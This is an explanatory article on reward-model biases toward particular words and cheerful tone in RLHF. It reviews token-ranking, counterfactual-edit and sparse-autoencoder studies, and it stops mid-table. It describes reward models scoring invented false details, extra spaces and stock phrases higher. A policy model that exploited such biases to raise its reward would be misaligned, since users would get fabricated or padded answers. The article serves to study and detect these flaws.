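# Biases towards particular words and emotional tone in reward models

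## What is a reward model, and what would count as a bias in its choice of words?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that estimates how much people would prefer that response. Developers of chat assistants use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an assistant to produce high-scoring responses. If the reward model scores responses higher for certain words or a cheerful tone, whether or not these make the response better, the assistant learns from those higher scores too.

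The question of whether reward models have such biases goes back to an Oxford study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used ten open reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The smallest model scored "miraculous" just above "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. The researchers described that model as putting emotional content before grammatical correctness.

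That is one pair of words in one small model. Whether it reflects a general pattern depends on where the scores come from and what we compare them with.

### How comparisons become a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. For each pair, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, which becomes the chosen response, while the other becomes the rejected one. In an example from *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, the rater picks a longer response that adds the Eiffel Tower and the year 987 over one that reads "Paris." Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but almost everyone reduces the answer to chosen and rejected before training. The label does not record why the rater chose. Facts, length and tone may all have influenced the choice, and the reward model has to combine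 them into a single number.

The developers then start from an existing language model, called the base model, which reads text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. They add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into the score. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train reasoning models, the base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, and a single pass through the preference data gave the best results. The model behind the "miraculous" ranking has two billion parameters. Its developer fine-tuned it on the Skywork preference dataset, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. That dataset contains roughly 80,000 pairs and also underlies the reward models in *Skywork-Reward* (2024).

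Training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the predicted preference is 50%. A gap of 1 means that the model expects 73% of choices to go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

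Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the quantity to minimise, which for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 1 adds 0.31 to the sum before averaging. A tie adds 0.69, and a pair in which the chosen response trails by 1 adds 1.31. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

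The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to every score for a given prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. In the Oxford study of ten models, the average token scored about −30 in one model and about +17 in another for the same question. A score therefore can't be interpreted on its own, but the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt in the same model can. That gap converts into a percentage only if the developers trained the model with this formula.

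In RLHF, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting distribution. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the policy on the same preference pairs without a separate reward model.

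### Words, tone and grammar

The statement "The model likes emotional, ungrammatical words" combines three claims that need different evidence. Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has left the warehouse, and the reference answer is "Your parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday."

A reward model has a lexical bias if its score changes with the choice of word or word form in a way that the quality of the answer doesn't justify. For example, replacing "left" with "departed" might change the score even though the answer is no better or worse. The model has an affective bias if its score changes with emotional tone without such a justification, for example when "Wonderful news!" is added to the start of an answer. The claim about grammar, that an incorrect form such as "leaved" gets a *higher* score than the correct one, is a narrow and rather surprising version of lexical bias.

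Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If a model scores cheerful answers higher, that is not evidence about how it treats grammar, since most cheerful sentences are grammatical. A model can also rank words oddly for reasons other than grammar. In the Oxford test, a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" above "love", and both are nouns. "Miraculous" and "miracle" differ in part of speech and possibly in emotional force, and they are also different tokens that were used differently in the training text. We can't tell from their order alone which difference caused it.

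### What one has to compare a score with

Many words deserve a high score. "Love" is a better answer than "ransomware" to the question about the greatest thing ever, so a reward model should score "love" higher. The small model ranked "ransomware" near the bottom.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as any language model that evaluates responses, including reward models. The paper counts a judge as biased only when the score shifts systematically with qualities of the response that don't matter for the task, such as tone or verbosity, while the qualities that do matter stay fixed. By this definition, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error but has not shown bias.

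Zhou and colleagues illustrate what they call sentiment bias with a pair of responses about decimals. They list this bias separately from sycophancy, which is favouring a response because it agrees with or flatters the user. One response says in a regretful tone that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other says in an excited tone that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The responses differ in both tone and arithmetic, so a judge that picks the cheerful one might just be bad at decimals. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues measure the bias on cases that the judge had decided correctly before they changed the tone.

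Someone still has to decide which qualities the definition counts as irrelevant, and this is hard to do for tone. Lambert gives the example of a user who writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. A blunt response tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful and then gives similar advice. Many people would consider the warmer response a better answer to that message, so warmth is arguably part of the task here.

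Votes on Arena, a public site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, also suggest that a preference for warmth can be reasonable. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to label the tone of the answers and found that very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of about 0.58 in reward, so a reward model that added this much for a very positive tone, in two answers otherwise alike, would match the voters. The suitable tone also varies with the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them. Arena acknowledges that the analysis is observational, and cheerful answers may have been better in other ways too, but the result is enough to show that we can't assume every reward for warmth is a mistake.

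So a claim of bias needs a standard, and researchers have used several.

People's own judgements are the obvious standard for deciding what counts as a bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote full answers to have more of a single feature, such as jargon or list formatting, and asked three people per pair which version they preferred. For each feature, they then computed skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the altered version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from that of the human majority. They consider a model ideal if it has zero miscalibration and a skew close to the human one, which need not be 50%.

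A reward model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the jargon in the first fifty of 100 pairs and the model prefers it only in the other fifty, both skews are 50%, but miscalibration is 100%. A large skew doesn't necessarily mean high miscalibration either. The study reports an 89.5% preference for answers in list form, but the four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and for vague answers, they disagreed in more than half. The five features did not include grammar or emotional tone as such.

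The human standard is less reliable for single words. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average between two models was 0.55. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. This fits the suspicion that reward models overvalue emotional concepts, but the visitors were a self-selected group who saw pictures and answered a differently worded question, which may explain part of the disagreement.

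Raters can also have odd tastes in words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) presents experimental evidence that human evaluators favour some of the words that language models overuse, and suggests that people who skim unfamiliar text may take such words as a sign of quality. A reward model that learned this preference would agree with its raters but still give higher scores for words that add nothing to the answer. Agreement with raters therefore shows how accurately the model has learned their preferences, but not whether those preferences track quality.

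A second approach uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of the same answer that differ, as far as possible, in one feature, like the parcel sentence with and without "Wonderful news!". This is the best way to find out what caused a difference in score, but it doesn't show whether the difference was deserved, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also had people judge their pairs.

The remaining option is to lay down in advance what the right ordering would be. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this for expressions of uncertainty. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for a phrase of doubt, they require of a reward model that is capable of the task

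$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Expressing doubt should lower a reward model's score for a correct answer and raise it for a wrong one. Researchers tested five open reward models, including the leader of a public ranking, on benchmark questions with short but complete answers. All five preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong answer. When the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", the models' accuracy in identifying it fell by 22.6% on average. A few words changed the ranking of answers, as a lexical bias would, but those words carry meaning, and judging the models to be wrong depends on accepting that doubt should affect scores as described above.

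Whether a reward model should favour standard grammar depends on the prompt, even though most sentences have a correct form. Lambert describes preference pairs for the instruction to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase letters. In these pairs, the chosen response breaks the ordinary rules of capitalisation and the rejected one follows them, so a reward model is right to give the nonstandard response a high score.

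### Unusual inputs

The standard also has to suit the kind of input. Reward models learn from full responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a newer family of open models on 26 million curated pairs, allowing up to 16,000 tokens of text at a time. The Oxford search used a single token as the entire response, and many of those tokens were not words. The three-billion-parameter model gave one of its lowest scores, −11.4, to the code fragment ".assertFalse". Human raters are unlikely to have compared that fragment with "love".

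A reward model still returns a score for an input unlike its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley-Terry score as a local approximation of whatever raters responded to in the answers they saw. The training data do little to constrain the score far from those answers, so an odd ranking may come from a real pattern in people's choices or from the way the network happens to extrapolate. "Miraculous" is less strange than a code fragment, because the prompt asked for one word, but it is still very different from the paragraphs the model was trained on.

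Christian and colleagues acknowledge that one-word answers restrict what one can conclude, and that it remains unclear how the patterns they found interact with the rest of RLHF. Their rankings are evidence about ordinary answers only with some further link, for instance if a reward model shows the same preference when it compares a full sentence containing the word with an equally good sentence without it.

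## How can one find out which words a reward model rewards?

The most direct method is to give a reward model every token in its vocabulary and sort the scores. Christian and colleagues borrowed the idea from a programmer who pointed out that there are only four billion floating-point numbers, so one can test a maths function on all of them. Vocabularies are far smaller, with about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

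### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The candidate answers to the question about the greatest thing ever included English words and word fragments, text in other languages, code, emoji and blank space. The ten models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and come from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

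One could instead look at which words a chatbot is most likely to give as an answer. The researchers tried this with Google's Gemma models and got messier lists, because answers of any kind often begin with "The" or "A". Some base versions of Gemma also gave high probabilities to "Pizza" and "Chocolate", which are far from the top of the reward models' lists.

Some form of "love" ranked first in eight of the ten reward models. Further down, the lists differ a lot, even between models from the same developer. One developer's two-billion-parameter model, which starts from Gemma 2, gave high scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The same developer's three-billion-parameter model, which starts from Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "imagination",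 "opportunity" and "discovery".

The lowest scores differ even more. The smaller model gave them to slurs and words for violence and abuse, while the larger one gave them mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers affected the smaller model more, and training for helpfulness the larger one. This is a guess, since developers document their training poorly and the two models also have different base models. Both gave very low scores to ordinary words for some minority groups, possibly because those words appear often in rejected responses.

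A third model from this developer, with eight billion parameters, ranked the end-of-text marker second in its vocabulary. Three code fragments, including "InterruptedException", were in its top twenty. These scores probably come from extrapolation. An exhaustive search can find such oddities without anyone suspecting them first.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the scores are, though, which matters for the best-known example. The small model gave "miraculous" 3.875 and "miracle" 3.859. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.016 means a predicted preference of 50.4%. The published scores of about this size are all multiples of 1/64, so the two words are one rounding step apart. The scores of the vocabulary's two lowercase tokens for "love", which differ only in whether a space comes first, are further apart, at 0.03. "Miraculous" and "miracle" are better described as tied. This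 suggests that the model gives an adjective about the same score as the related noun, which is a weaker claim than that it prefers the wrong form.

In all ten models, the distribution of scores has a positive skew, meaning most tokens score low and a few score much higher. The skewness ranges from 0.07 (almost symmetric) to 1.76. Christian and colleagues note that this may suit RLHF, where the policy moves towards the highest scores and differences among the best responses matter most. One would also expect some skew because few tokens in the vocabulary are sensible answers to the question.

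To find out what makes two models rank words alike, the researchers computed a rank correlation for every pair of models. They then tried to predict it from whether the two models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were in RewardBench rank. Each factor predicted the correlations on its own, but when the factors were combined, closeness in RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the predictive power. The final regression kept RewardBench rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), and explained 80% of the variance in the correlations.

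The base model made a small contribution, which Christian and colleagues take as a sign that reward models inherit quirks from it. But ten models are too few to separate these influences well. The three highest-ranked models all start from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and those at ranks 10, 11 and 12 all start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so models close in rank tend to share a base model and a size. A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), used the same exhaustive search but added reward models that the researchers trained themselves under controlled conditions.

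A word may score highly just because it answers the question well. As a partial check, Christian and colleagues also scored every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" and compared the results with those for the best thing. A high score on both questions suggests that the word's fit with the question isn't the whole explanation. "Sonder" scored highly on both, but so did "depends", which is a reasonable reply to either question, so someone still has to look at the words. One can also regress the scores on words' emotional value or frequency in English to test for general patterns across many words.

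The search also becomes impractical once the answer has more than one token, because 256,000 tokens can form about 65 billion two-token responses. For longer strings, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that starts from some text and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the network's gradients to find swaps likely to raise the score. It isn't guaranteed to find the best string.

### Changing one thing in a full answer

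Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem of one-word answers, because both versions can be ordinary responses of any length. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a definition that works for any feature one can describe. Let $A$ be a feature such as "ends with the exact phrase 'Hope this helps!'". For each prompt $x$, make pairs of responses in which $y_{+}$ has the feature and $y_{-}$ lacks it but is otherwise the same. The strength of the bias is the average difference in reward:

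$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{+}) - r(x,y_{-})\big]$$

A positive value means that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with the feature. One could instead compare natural responses that have the feature with ones that don't, but interesting features can be very rare. For example, none of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled for their Python questions ended with "Hope this helps!".

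Researchers now usually have a language model write the edited versions. Wang and colleagues tell the model to make the smallest edit that adds the feature and to keep the length, style and tone the same. They also tell it to leave existing mistakes alone, because correcting them would change the quality of the answer. To study affective bias, researchers would have to drop the instruction about tone.

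It is difficult to change only one thing in a text. To test whether a reward model favours exclamation marks, we could replace each one with a full stop or delete it. These are different comparisons, because deletion also leaves the sentence without closing punctuation. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, raise this problem and add that an edit meant to shorten an answer can also remove the final full stop. Adding "Wonderful news!" to the message about the parcel makes it more cheerful, but it also makes it longer, adds an exclamation mark and tells the customer that the delivery is good news. A third version that begins with "Shipping update:" would help separate the effect of cheerfulness from the effect of having an opening phrase.

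Wang and colleagues try to limit such side effects by using three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). A bias that appears with all three is less likely to be caused by a quirk of one rewriter. For 16 of the 17 features in the final test, more than 90% of the rewritten responses had the intended feature. The exception, a feature about long bullet points, was present in 77%. GPT-5 mini also compared the edits with the originals and rated the vast majority 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else.

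But when two rewriters added the same feature to the same response, the resulting changes in reward correlated at only 0.51 to 0.53, so much of the effect in a single pair must come from how the rewriter made the edit. The overall distributions of changes were more similar across rewriters, so an average over many pairs is better evidence than any striking example.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The model favoured only bold text on 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 requests for how-to guides. A phrase or tone that makes no difference on average could likewise have a large effect for one kind of request.

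A separate check is still needed to tell whether the higher score was deserved. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a reward model's choices with human judgments and found that the model went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations across all five features. Fein and colleagues didn't need human judges because their benchmark questions have known answers, but a condolence message has no correct answer to check against.

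Wang and colleagues use another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge. They call a feature a bias if the reward model scores responses with it higher on average, but the judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time. This is practical for thousands of pairs, but if the judge also tends to pick emotional wording, the method will not count emotional wording as a bias.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

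Before testing a feature with counterfactual pairs, someone has to suspect that it matters. Wang and colleagues also automated the search for features to test. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice, workplace emails and questions about political figures, and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.

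The researchers then inverted the scores of several answers to the same prompt, so that the highest-scoring answers looked like the worst. A language model read the answers with these scores and proposed features that might explain the differences. The researchers hoped that inverting the scores would lead it to notice faults that the reward model was rewarding. For each proposed feature, a rewriter produced counterfactual pairs, which the reward model and the judge evaluated. The search kept the features that best combined high reward with low approval from the judge, and a language model proposed variations of them. After five rounds, the remaining features had to pass a test on new prompts with all three rewriters, and the researchers removed duplicates and harmless features by hand.

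This produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. Some of the 17 concern particular words, such as "Hope this helps!" at the end of coding answers or technical terms from cognitive psychology in answers about whether the assistant is conscious. Others concern content, such as a claim to have searched the web.

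The strangest finding was that the reward model favoured extra spaces between words. It came from the questions about politics, where one of the sampled answers contained a typo. This led the search to typos as a candidate feature, and from there to extra spaces. The values below come from the batches of prompts used during the search.

| Round | Feature added to the answer | Average change in reward | Judge's preference for the edited answer |
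|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 60% for the answer with triple spaces. The judge almost never chose that answer. When Wang and colleagues tried the same edit on the other topics, the bias appeared for most, but not all, conversational prompts that called for plain text. The first two rows show that the reward model lowers the score for misspellings and doubled words, so it doesn't reward errors in general, at least not in complete answers to these questions.

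The other main finding concerns invented facts. For questions about events that never happened, the search found that the reward model might favour a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader pattern and wrote their own description of it: specific, false details about the event that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average (±0.51), which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93%. The judge preferred the versions with invented details only 15.6% of the time. This effect is much larger than the one for spacing, but it isn't a lexical bias, since the edits changed what the answers claimed. It also shows that the feature a search describes may be only a special case of what the reward model responds to.

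To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model's scores and checked whether the first step would propose them. The biases involved openings like "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. The language model often found the planted feature even with a lot of noise, provided that a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share did not. The exact success rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition, but the result suggests that this step would have difficulty finding a bias towards an unusual word such as "sonder", which hardly any sampled answer would contain. Repeated variation can find features that were absent at the start, as it did with triple spaces. With the same total number of candidates, five rounds of refinement did better than proposing everything at once, though the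 researchers ran each version only once.

The detailed results apply to one reward model and to artificial prompts. Wang and colleagues kept to the Skywork-V2 family because the judge was expensive to run. A later project, *RewardExplainer* (2026), used language models to explain the scores that another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave to 50 pairs of responses. It filtered the explanations with counterfactual tests and identified six mechanisms that might inflate scores. One was "polished or prestigious language", which is closer to a preference for certain words than spacing or false quotations are. A sample of 50 pairs can suggest a bias but is too small to show how common it is.

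Other methods search for individual responses that a reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide this search, so nobody has to list suspicious features beforehand. The examples they find can help train a better model, but they are less convenient for finding out which words a model rewards, because one still has to work out what the failures have in common and whether it has anything to do with wording.

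### Looking at the model's internal activity

All the methods so far treat the reward model as a closed box. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look inside. At each token, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, $h$, and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

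$$h \approx \sum_i a_i f_i$$

Here each feature $f_i$ is a direction in the space of possible activity, and $a_i$ is its strength at the current token. Almost all the strengths are zero. Researchers read the passages where a feature is strong and give it a label, such as "repeated text". They can then set its strength to zero, which is called ablation, and see how much the reward changes. Unlike editing the text, this leaves every word in place.

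Riggs and Brinkmann did this in 2024 with a reward model of about seven billion parameters. It started from GPT-J, an early open language model, and was trained on Anthropic's public preference pairs. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. Ablating every feature would have been slow, so they first estimated all the effects with a faster approximation and then ablated the 300 features that looked most important. They looked only at the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of roughly 160,000.

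Several of the important features responded to set phrases. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised the reward of a response from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the reward for repeated text and for web addresses. In one test, a response with made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Features for an exchange of thanks raised the reward. When Riggs and Brinkmann added "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement "France's capital is Paris.", the reward rose considerably, although the addition is unrelated to France. Conceding that the user was right also raised it. This is fairly direct evidence that stock phrases can change the score of a complete answer, though it comes from one old and rather weak model.

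Ablating the features usually removed only part of these effects. When the researchers removed the features for thanks, the reward fell but in most cases stayed above that of the plain answer. For web addresses, removing the five strongest features did not close the gap. The model may represent the same thing in several overlapping features, or other aspects of the text may matter too. The test prompts were all under 100 tokens, so the effects could be weaker in longer conversations. Features for film titles and famous names looked important, but Riggs and Brinkmann couldn't use them to raise a score.

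In the discussion of the post, one reader doubted that the autoencoder was necessary, because developers can notice that many high-scoring answers contain "thank you" and add the phrase to other answers to see whether their scores change. The reply was that features also help check the edit by showing what else changed between the two versions. That seems right, and it would help with changing only one thing, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

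Another reader checked the training data for pairs where only one response contained "https://", the start of a web address. That response was rejected 940 times and chosen 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The model's penalty for web addresses therefore matches a strong pattern in the labels, but the pattern for "I don't know" is much weaker. The reader also pointed out that the model might handle ordinary responses more sensibly than it handled the artificial test sentences.

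Later work uses sparse autoencoders more systematically. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) finds features related to safety in an existing reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data. Wang and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders to look for undesirable features that raise the reward. They found this less fruitful than their search with language models, but still consider it promising.

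Even a readable label may not show whether a feature responds to a particular word or to an idea. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from the features of Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model, and lists the ones that matter most on a benchmark of truthfulness. The features' labels, taken from a public catalogue, include "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". A feature with the second label might respond to the idea that a statement is false, or mainly to the word "wrong". To find out, one would have to compare a response that uses the word with one that rejects the same claim in other terms.

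## Do reward models favour emotional wording?

Showing that a reward model favours emotional wording in general takes more than a few striking words at the top of a ranking. Christian and colleagues therefore matched the scores from their exhaustive token search with two sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words that people have rated as positive or negative. BING only labels each word positive or negative, while AFINN-111 gives it a value from −5 to 5.

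With both lexicons, positive words tended to score higher than negative ones as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". The researchers expected this, because a positive word is more likely to be a suitable answer.

They also looked at how much the score changes with the strength of the emotion. For each model, they fitted one straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words:

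$$r(x,w) \approx a + b\,s(w)$$

Here $s(w)$ is the emotional value of the word $w$, and the slope $b$ is the change in reward for one step on the scale. In eight of the ten models, the slope was steeper among the positive words. The average difference between the two slopes was statistically significant ($t(9) = 2.6$, $p < 0.05$). However, the test treats the ten models as independent, and several share a base model or a developer, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

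A steeper slope means that scores differ more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. The question alone could produce this difference, because "nice" is a poor answer to it and "love" is a good one, while "bad" and "catastrophic" are about equally unsuitable.

### Asking for the worst thing instead

The researchers repeated the analysis with two more questions, which asked for the best and the worst thing ever. The scores for "best" were very similar to those for "greatest", and nine of the ten models had a steeper slope among positive words. For "worst", negative words scored higher instead, and the slope was steeper among them on average, although only five of the ten models individually showed this steeper slope.

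This reversal is the most informative result in the analysis. If a reward model simply added points for positive words, it would add them whatever the question was. Suppose that the slope over all words has two parts: $t$, a constant preference for positive tone, and $f$, the effect of answering the question, which changes sign when "best" becomes "worst". Then

$$b_{\text{best}} = t + f, \qquad b_{\text{worst}} = t - f, \qquad t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b_{\text{best}} + b_{\text{worst}})$$

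For example, invented slopes of 0.5 and −0.3 would give 0.4 for answering the question and only 0.1 for tone. The slope can change sign only if $f$ is larger than $t$. Much of what looks like a preference for emotional words is therefore the model answering the question, as it should.

The models may still have a small constant preference for positive words, since only half had the steeper negative slope for "worst", while eight or nine had the steeper positive slope for the other two questions. But the calculation above assumes that "best" and "worst" are perfect opposites, and the scores suggest they aren't, since many words are bad answers to both questions. A neutral request such as "Name any English word" would be a better test. Christian and colleagues didn't include one, so we can't tell from their slopes how much tone matters when the question doesn't ask for something good or bad.

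They interpret the reversal differently, as a framing effect like those seen in people. When people compare an exciting holiday that has many drawbacks with a plain one that has few, they tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they prefer and when asked which to cancel. Reward models may do something similar, but a model that only scored how well each word answers the question would produce much the same reversal.

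In the gradient search for longer strings, the two-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring two-token string for the greatest thing contained "LOVE" and scored 9.0. Its highest-scoring one for the worst thing contained "despair" and scored 3.4. When the researchers dropped the words "in one word" and asked for the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring strings tended to avoid naming anything bad. One search started from a row of x's and ended with text that included "Never measurable, debated". The researchers suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where it would be appropriate.

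The lower scores for "worst" are weak evidence for this, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The evasive answers are more informative, because they scored higher than the other strings the search tried for the same question. But like "depends", they may just be reasonable replies.

### How people rank the same things

The comparison with visitors to the ranking site EloEverything is a stronger test. If "love" ranks highly only because it is a good answer, people should rank it and similar concepts highly too. The site's data covered 12,515 users and about 1.8 million comparisons of roughly 7,500 items. To make the models' task more like the visitors', the researchers changed the models' question to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored only the site's items, which average about two words.

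The mean rank correlation of 0.29 between models and visitors is a Kendall's $\tau$, which depends on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.29 means that a model and the visitors agree on the order of about 64% of pairs. The mean of 0.55 between two models corresponds to about 78%. So the models resemble one another more than they resemble these visitors. The highest correlation between any model and the visitors was 0.39.

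The direction of the disagreement partly fits an affective bias. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, "Gravity" seventh and "Breathing" about seventeenth, but each had an average rank of around 320 among the models. "Computer" fell from about 96th among the visitors to about 1,350th among the models. The items near the top of the models' lists, which included "Unconditional love", "Hope", "Happiness" and "Imagination", were mostly emotional or inner experiences.

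But rank 320 out of 7,500 is still in the top 5%, so the models still ranked the universe highly. Some of the largest gaps also have little to do with emotional tone. Visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, but its average rank among the models was 5,913, and "Black people" went from about 203rd to 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers caused these gaps. Visitors ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher, which goes against a simple preference for positive words.

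The human rankings also have problems beyond the visitors being self-selected. Visitors have no incentive to answer truthfully, and the researchers had no data on individual users. Anyone can add items at any time, so some ranks are much more reliable than others. "Evolution" had appeared in 3,195 comparisons, but the rapper "Mac Miller" in only six. The site's question, "Which do you rank higher?", is also ambiguous. Someone might put the universe first because everything else depends on it, but still say "love" if a friend asked for the greatest thing ever.

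### Common words

Christian and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to more common English words, using written and spoken word frequencies from the British National Corpus. Positive words may be more common than negative ones, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

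| Question | Frequency alone | With control for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control removed much of the effect for the two positive questions, as expected if common words had scored well partly because they were positive. For "worst", positive words are poor answers, so their greater frequency would have hidden some of the effect, which the control revealed.

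The number of models with a significant slope fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing and their scores were highly correlated. Counting the models that pass a significance threshold therefore appears to be a fairly unstable measure. If the control also limited the analysis to words in a sentiment lexicon, the smaller sample alone would have made some slopes lose significance.

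Still, the pattern appeared in eight of the ten models for "worst", which is hard to dismiss. Christian and colleagues compare it to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen often. It surprised them because a reward model should measure how good an answer is, not how common its words are. They suspect that the preference comes from the base model. If so, it is a lexical bias unrelated to emotion. It is only a tendency, though, since the smallest model gave some of its highest scores to the rare words "felicity" and "sonder".

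### Exclamation marks and emoji

Exclamation marks and emoji are easy to count and remove in full answers, so researchers have tested them more often than tone itself. They are only rough signs of enthusiasm, since exclamation marks can also appear in warnings.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first counted exclamation marks in existing preference data. In about 50,000 votes by Arena users, 18.5% of the preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of the others. But the preferred answers were also about 20% longer, which gave them more chances to contain one. In two datasets labelled by GPT-4, exclamation marks were slightly more common in the preferred answers in one (23.3% against 21.8%) and slightly less common in the other (22.5% against 24.0%). GPT-4 favoured emoji, but people did not.

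Arena's own analysis of later votes also found almost no link between emoji and votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an earlier posting of that analysis from April 2025, reports a regression that controls for tone, length and formatting. The coefficient for the number of emoji was −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a controlled test. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs by taking answers that contained it and removing it, then checked which version a model scored higher or chose. The table shows how often the version *with* the pattern won, counting ties as half. A model unaffected by the pattern would be close to 50%, and with 200 pairs a result within about seven points of that could be chance.

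| Model | How it judges | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Chatbot that compares answers | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
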